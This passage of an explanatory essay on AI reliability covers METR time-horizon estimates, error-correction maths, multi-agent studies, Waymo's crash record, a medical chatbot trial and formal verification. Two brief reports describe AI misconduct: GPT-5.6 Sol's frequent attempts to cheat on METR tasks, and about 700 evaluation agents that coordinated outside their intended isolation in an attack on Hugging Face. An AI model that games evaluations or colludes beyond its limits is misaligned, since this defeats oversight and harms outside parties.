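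Claude Opus 4.5 fitted Ord's model much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's estimates of its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, where Ord's model predicts 93 minutes. METR had few long tasks, so its 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But even at the low end of that range, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than METR's estimate.

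By February 2026, Ord had given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success rate = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the task length, λ sets the overall time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes. It stays constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, the two models give these predictions:

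| Failure rate | Length completed 80% of the time | Length completed 99% of the time | Success on a 19-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 20% |

A falling failure rate thus makes an agent better at very long tasks but much worse at completing short ones with near-certainty. The falling rate still doesn't explain Opus 4.5's 27 minutes, which puzzled Ord because Hamilton's k for that model was about the same as for other agents. Ord also points out that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with the reliability that much useful work requires. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks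 to measure them.

### Unlucky slips or impossible tasks?

Averaging over many tasks can make the hourly failure rate seem to fall even when it doesn't fall within any single task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success in each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is 60%. A constant hourly rate of 60% would predict 36% for two-hour tasks and 13% for four-hour tasks, but the true averages are 45% and 33%, because almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks.

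METR's data contain a mixture of this sort. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore depends as much on which task the agent gets as on luck. Random slips build up over many steps, but a task that an agent fails every time probably requires something it can't do. Running it again won't help, though better training might.

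Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In the example above, an agent succeeds in both of two independent runs of a one-hour task 45% of the time, as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that these two rates must be equal in a broad family of models whenever the failure rate within each task is constant. In METR's original data, five leading AI models succeeded in both runs more often than this equality predicts, which counts against a constant or falling average failure rate. The result relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's larger task set it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same pattern could also arise if human time is only a rough guide to difficulty. Zhao recommends experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

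### Later systems and ordinary work

Horizons have grown quickly since Opus 4.5. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about nine times Opus 4.5's. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon is therefore at most about a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio still somewhat below Ord's original prediction. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's frequent attempts to cheat. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

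The increase makes it hard to argue that the problem of compounding errors hasn't improved, but it doesn't establish that scale alone caused the improvement. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification and other software around the models, and adds that a 50% success rate is no evidence of reliable performance.

METR's tasks may also be easier for agents than ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR acknowledging that none of its tasks involve other agents and very few penalize a single mistake. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen.

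iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives success rates that OpenAI published for agents doing its own research work. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, so the expected rate for the longer tasks would be only 21%. The agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code to run models, so here too a mixture of easy and hard tasks may explain why the actual rate was higher than 21%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they assign as the models improved.

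Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some discrepancy because it times people who are new to a task, and they may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the work. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated lengths three or four times as long as Naam's estimates.

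### Catching mistakes before they spread

The calculation pⁿ no longer applies once an agent can find and repair its mistakes. Suppose the agent that is right 99% of the time has a check after each step. The check catches nine errors in ten, never rejects a correct step, and makes the agent retry any step it rejects. The chance of an undetected error is then about 0.1% per step, and the agent completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Ordinary programming often has such checks, because the agent can see when a program doesn't run.

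Repeated votes can do much better, as they did in the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that there is only one tempting wrong move, and that the first move to get m votes ahead wins. The wrong move then wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^m)

If p is 99%, a lead of three votes lets an error through about once in 970,000 moves. The puzzle has 1,048,575 moves, so about a third of attempts finish without a mistake. A lead of four votes reduces errors to one in 96 million moves, and 99% of attempts succeed. The larger lead requires roughly one more vote per move.

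John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts, as long as the parts fail rarely enough and independently. So failures on long tasks with checkable steps mostly reflect poor engineering, though a better model also helps. Some steps, such as choosing a research question, are harder to check because nobody can judge them until much later. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

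People's success rates may drop less than agents' on long tasks because people are better at noticing and fixing their own errors. Ord suggested this in 2025, but also noted that the human data combine people of different abilities. Mixing abilities, like mixing easy and hard tasks, can make a failure rate seem to fall.

### When more agents help

A developer can also divide a task among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps when every design has the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with at most four agents per team.

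They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents work separately and the software joins their results without comparing them. In the centralised design, a lead agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In the decentralised design, agents discuss the problem with one another. The hybrid design has both a lead agent and some direct discussion. The success rates below are averages across models.

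| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | about 55% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | about 21% |
| Common business activities | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% |

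Teams did best on financial analysis because its parts are largely separate. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Planning in Minecraft is sequential. A single agent might look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents used tokens they needed for reasoning.

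Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of these results to derive a rule that extra agents do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule is rough, since a decentralised team improved on a single agent at business activities, where the single agent already scored 63%. Most of the uncertainty in the calculation comes from an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, though it correctly predicts the best design for 87% of them. More capable AI models did better on average under every design, so improving the AI model was a safer choice than adding agents.

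Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't measure the increase in failed tasks. Single agents already failed 53% of tasks, so the failure rate could not have risen 17-fold. Independent teams failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many.

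Larger teams also use more computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents that build web applications, found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams. The study did not measure the quality of the work.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues read records of tasks that teams of agents had failed and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. Some came from how developers had set up the team, as when agents ignored their assigned role or kept going when they should have stopped. Others arose between agents, as when one withheld information or ignored what another had told it. The rest were failures to check the result properly. Different readers classified the failures in nearly the same way, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

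Most of these failures would be familiar to the manager of a human team, and Cemri and colleagues argue that a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. This suggests that the failures are due more to engineering than to a lack of scale. Their list doesn't establish that a single agent would have succeeded at the same tasks, so the matched comparison by Kim and colleagues is a useful complement.

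### Voters who make the same mistake

The independent teams in that comparison never voted, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether a majority vote can correct errors. If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong far less often than a single agent.

Now suppose all the agents share a misconception on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer. On the other 90% they err independently, at a rate that keeps each agent's overall accuracy at 80%.

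| Number of agents | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if agents share a misconception on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10% |

If their errors are independent, 25 agents are wrong on about one in 2,700 questions. The shared misconception raises that to one in ten, and adding more agents would not lower it. Each agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing agents individually would not reveal the difference.

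Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Using models from different companies only partly helps, because the companies train on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and three co-authors, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong answers to a four-option question, the two models would agree only a third of the time.

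The study also found that larger and more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their designs and developers differed. Scale may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by asking another model. A check that works in a different way, such as running the code or asking a person with separate information, is more likely to catch them. Theory explains why independence matters, but it can't predict how independent two particular models will be on a new task.

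### When disturbances grow

Errors can also travel in a circle. One agent makes a false claim, a second repeats it, and the first takes the repetition as confirmation. The gain, g, is the average number of new errors that each error causes in the next round. If g is below 1, the disturbance dies out, and a single error leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

errors. That is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and 10 for a gain of 0.9. If the gain is above 1, each round on average brings more errors than the last, until nearly every agent has accepted the false claim or something outside the loop stops it.

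Suppose every agent in a team of four sends its claims to the other three, and each recipient accepts and repeats a false claim 30% of the time. The gain is 3 × 0.3, or 0.9. Adding a fifth agent raises it to 1.2, so the same error now spreads, although no agent has become less reliable. A better model that repeats only 20% of false claims would lower the gain to 0.8. Scale can therefore lower or raise the gain, depending on whether a developer uses it for better agents or for more of them. A lead agent that checks claims before passing them on also lowers the gain.

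Engineers can calculate the gain of an electronic amplifier before they build it. To do the same for a team of agents, a designer would need to know how readily one agent accepts another's mistakes, which varies with the task and the wording of the message. Some of the theory is missing, because the mathematics of gain is well established but there is no reliable way to predict the numbers that go into it for agents.

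In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation. The agents were meant to work in isolation, so their communication with one another was an engineering failure. Tests of single agents would not have measured the risk of their acting together.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

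On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Several of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at or near junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained the failure a few days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff that it is safe to go. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo didn't say how many crossings went wrong, so we can't calculate a success rate.

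A queue of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose, for illustration, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. On an ordinary day, requests are spread out because cars meet broken traffic lights at different times and places, but the power cut made them arrive together.

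There may also have been feedback, because a stopped car holds up traffic, which puts other cars in unusual situations and may lead them to ask for help too. Waymo acknowledged that its delays contributed to congestion, but its account doesn't include the measurements needed to estimate how strong any feedback was.

More capable driving software would probably have needed less confirmation, so scale might have helped. But the immediate cause was a staffing and design problem. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation procedure early in its deployment and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. The relevant mathematics had existed for more than a century, since Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how telephone exchanges cope with bursts of calls. Waymo's crash rates would not have revealed the problem, because they count collisions, and a car that stops in a junction can block a street without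 hitting anything.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests for help in the next power cut. An earthquake or thick smoke could still cause many cars to request help at once, and Waymo would then need either enough staff to handle the surge or cars that can move out of the way without help.

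## How much evidence high-stakes use requires

The Waymo cars that stalled in the December 2025 power cut caused delays, but a driverless car that fails to notice a child can kill the child. When a single error can do that much harm, people need assurance, meaning evidence or proof that failures are rarer than a stated rate. Scaling laws can't provide it because they predict average loss, and a mistake made once in a million uses hardly changes an average.

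An ordinary test doesn't provide enough evidence for high-stakes use. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a 1,000-question test, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 90% chance. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model fails once in 10,000 questions or once in a million.

### The rule of three

A perfect record does establish an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

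(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees 1,000 correct answers and no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a perfect score would happen less than 5% of the time. With one failure in n answers, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

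Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. To show that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, doctors would have to check 30,000 conversations and find no dangerous advice. To show fewer than one in a million, they would have to check three million. The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use, someone notices every failure, and the system stays the same throughout.

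### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

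Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the percentage error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

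*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, suggests that a company could use more cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet that large would expose the public to the cars while their safety was still in doubt.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* who had reworked the calculation with colleagues raised a different objection, that nobody relies on mileage alone. Developers also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and test tracks, so the question is how much the driving adds to it. In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than a human driver, but see a 10% chance that a hidden fault makes it ten times more dangerous. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the hidden fault falls to about one in 2,000. The rule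 of three, which ignores the earlier evidence, shows only that the death rate is below 6 per 100 million miles. The more optimistic answer depends on the engineers' 90% being right and assumes that they have thought of every way the car could be dangerous.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical systems have to meet a much stricter standard than cars. They are required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one in a billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such a requirement.

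If a program has run for T hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take 114,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers would still need more than a century, and the tester would have to reproduce the conditions of use accurately throughout.

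Littlewood and Strigini then considered other evidence that might fill the gap. They thought it could justify more confidence, but not anything close to 10⁻⁹. A good record with similar programs helps less when the new program does something different. Several teams can write separate versions and have the programs vote on the output, but the versions may share mistakes, as language models do. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

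This argument was about conventional software, so it doesn't show that learned systems are uniquely hard to trust. People already fly in aircraft whose software nobody has tested for a billion hours. But engineers can read conventional code and reason about what each part does, and they can't yet do the same with a trillion parameters. Trust in a learned system therefore depends more on testing.

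Driving requires less evidence because the human safety standard is much lower. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate that some critical systems have to beat. A company with several thousand cars can collect enough evidence to test them against that standard within a few years.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's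 injury-crash rate would be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower.

The table gives the number of crashes with any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
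| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Even if Waymo's cars were lucky, and their long-run rate would normally produce 9 such crashes over this distance, that rate would still be about 85% lower than the rate for human drivers.

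Waymo's own staff produced these figures, but from public crash reports and with a peer-reviewed method. An earlier paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles, over which Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The researchers read the reports of hundreds of incidents between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that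 difference could be due to chance. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to draw a useful conclusion.

Some of Waymo's advantage comes from the comparison group, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair way to measure the effect on today's roads, but they warn that beating the average driver does not make a car "safe". Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answered this with a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

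Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes involving 64 Waymo cars, 31 of which had nobody inside. But airbags inflate whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes that set off an airbag were also rarer, by 82%, so empty cars can't account for most of the difference.

Waymo's record is the strongest evidence that a learned system can earn trust without a full theory of how it works. At least for injuries on city streets, it counts against the premise that deployed systems keep failing in ways that larger or better-trained models don't fix. But Waymo also relies on costly sensors, safety reviews before each release and staff who can advise the cars remotely, so its record isn't evidence that scale alone is enough. The record also doesn't cover every kind of driving, since none of the five cities has much snow and Waymo suspended its motorway service in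 May 2026 to fix how the cars handled construction sites.

### Deaths and software updates

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average only 1.1 fatal crash involvements over 50 million miles and would have a one in three chance of having none.

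By June 2026 the expected number had risen to about six. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, reports one death in federal records for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him and drove off. Waymo's method would count this crash even though its car seems not to have caused it. One fatal crash in 271 million miles would give an upper bound of about 1.7 per 100 million, below the human rate. Two would give 2.3, slightly above it. The result isn't secure because a single crash can change it. Waymo does not yet publish a separate death rate because it considers the mileage too low.

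Waymo's staff have also reconstructed past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations test the software only against mistakes that human drivers make, and a driverless car might kill people in ways that no human driver would.

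Software updates make all these figures harder to interpret. A new version may fix one fault and introduce another, so miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Waymo pools the results from all its versions because each would have too little data on its own. In the spring of 2026, its cars covered about 17 million miles a month. If a version stayed in use for one month and caused no deaths, the rule of three would show only that its death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

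Results from earlier versions should still count as evidence, because most of the system usually stays the same and engineers test the changes before releasing them. The pooled record is also evidence about how the company works. Earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues take their own similar figure as a sign that Waymo has maintained safety while changing its technology. A good history of updates is a reason to expect the next one to be safe, but one bad update could still affect every car in the fleet at once.

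Language models may be harder to judge in this way. Retraining can change all of a model's parameters, so its developer can't point to a part that stayed the same. A model's mistakes are also harder to count than crashes, because a person who follows bad advice may never find out it was bad.

### Chatbots and patients

In medical advice, a model's test score can be far from its performance in use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The choices ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

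Some participants consulted one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone, on average | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
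| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on the course of action. Access to a model that could name a relevant condition 95% of the time therefore gave people no measurable benefit.

Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them the user began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those 16 did the user add to it later. Many participants who received a correct suggestion left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation,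 and only about a third of those were right, so the user had to work out which to believe.

The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An average score over many conversations would hide such dangerous instability.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these problems. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. When a language model played the patient, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. According to Nature Asia (2026), Bean and colleagues concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care.

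All three models came out in the spring of 2024, so the study can't show how people would fare with the models of late 2026. A model that reliably prompted users for missing symptoms would remove one of the main causes of failure, and developers can train for that. More medical knowledge would have helped less, since the models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case.

Using a model differently has produced better results. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied almost 40,000 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had software that used GPT-4o to check their notes in the background and warn them of possible errors. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI took part in the study, and trained clinicians are better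 placed than patients to judge a suggestion. But Bean and colleagues had also tested GPT-4o, so the better results can't be due to scale.

Neither study comes close to showing that serious errors are rare. Ten scenarios are enough to reveal a large weakness in how people and models work together, but not to show that a chatbot misses an emergency less than once in 10,000 conversations.

### What a proof about a network can cover

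Formal verification is an alternative to running more trials. It uses a computer program to prove that a network's output will satisfy a stated condition for every input in a stated range. A successful proof covers infinitely many inputs, including ones that no tester would have tried.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y and the other computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two. A quick verification method bounds each neuron separately. Each can produce at most 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but higher than necessary, because the two neurons can never both be active. If the verifier checks the cases x ≥ y and x < y separately, one neuron is zero in each case, so it can prove that the output never exceeds 1.

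Splitting into cases gives exact answers, but every neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them without checking each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks of that size that were designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would never classify the way as clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. They also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case.

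Later tools have verified some image-recognition networks with millions of parameters. An annual competition for these tools has included a network with 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to check changes to a few pixels. Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify a large photograph classifier against small changes to the image. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. All of these networks are far smaller than the leading language models.

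Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. Researchers could write one for the aircraft networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. A driverless car's network receives pixels from cameras, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually prove something narrower, such as that small changes to a particular photograph won't change the network's answer. That answer can still be wrong. If the network mistakes a pedestrian in the photograph for a shadow, the proof shows that it will make the same mistake on the slightly changed versions.

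A proof also assumes that its description of the world is accurate. The result about approaching aircraft holds only if the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly. Many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers, and researchers have found inputs for which the rounding breaks a supposedly proven guarantee.

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the network by putting a simple safeguard around it. For example, a learned system could recommend the dose for a drug pump, while a short, verified program refuses any dose above a fixed maximum. The network can then be any size, because the proof covers only the short program. This works where a simple rule separates safe actions from dangerous ones. It works less well for driving, where even stopping can be dangerous, or for diagnosis, where the right answer depends on the patient.

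People still have to choose the rule, and a proof can't correct a bad choice. Even if Epic had proved that its sepsis model calculated every score as designed, the model would still have missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

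## What mathematical theory has added to AI, and what it could add

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google told the largest annual machine learning conference that the field had become "alchemy". He and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, were receiving an award for a paper from ten years earlier. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemists had discovered real techniques, such as ways to make glass and dye cloth. But he thought researchers were now building systems for health care and public debate with methods they didn't understand, and he asked for simple experiments and theorems to explain those methods.

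Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, replied that working technology has usually come before its theory. Telescopes preceded the theory of optics, for example, and steam engines preceded thermodynamics. He thought demands for theory had already done harm once, by leading researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade. The dispute bears on the last premise of the argument against scale, that mathematics can supply what AI is missing.

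### What thermodynamics did for engines

History supports LeCun on the order of events. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. But the theory then established something that engine builders had not known. An engine can turn at most this share of its heat into work:

1 − T_cold/T_hot

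T_hot is the temperature of the heat source and T_cold is the temperature at which the engine gives off waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100°C and cooling water at 20°C limit efficiency to 21%, however large the engine. Steam at 550°C raises the limit to 64%. Engineers could see from the formula that they needed hotter engines, not bigger ones. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up parts of the plan, but his engine used much less fuel than the steam engines of the time.

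The limit theorems about AI are less useful than the limit on a heat engine's efficiency, which an engineer can calculate from two temperatures and compare with the engine's actual efficiency. Majumdar's ceiling on reliability is the nearest equivalent, but the quantities in it are usually hard to measure for a real task.

LeCun's examples also leave out technologies that began with theory, such as language modelling. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026), the notes for a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, traces next-token prediction to a 1948 paper by Claude Shannon. Shannon asked how well simple statistics could imitate English. To imitate it with pairs of words, he opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied the word after it. He thought longer sequences would be interesting, but he was working by hand,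 and "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage". The loss in today's scaling laws comes from his measure of information, and the floor E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of what he called entropy.

Theory was misleading about the value of large models. Classical statistics implied that a model with too many parameters would fit the accidents of its training data and do badly on new data. It also gave researchers reason to fear that simple training methods would get stuck in poor solutions. Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the success of large neural networks contradicted both expectations. Theorists have since partly explained this success, but only after developers had ignored the warnings.

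### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Theory has helped more directly with choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the loss rises sharply and training fails. Developers can try hundreds of combinations of settings on a small model, but they may be able to afford only one training run for the largest.

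The best settings for a small model usually don't suit a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths, where width is the number of neurons in a layer. The best learning rate changed roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

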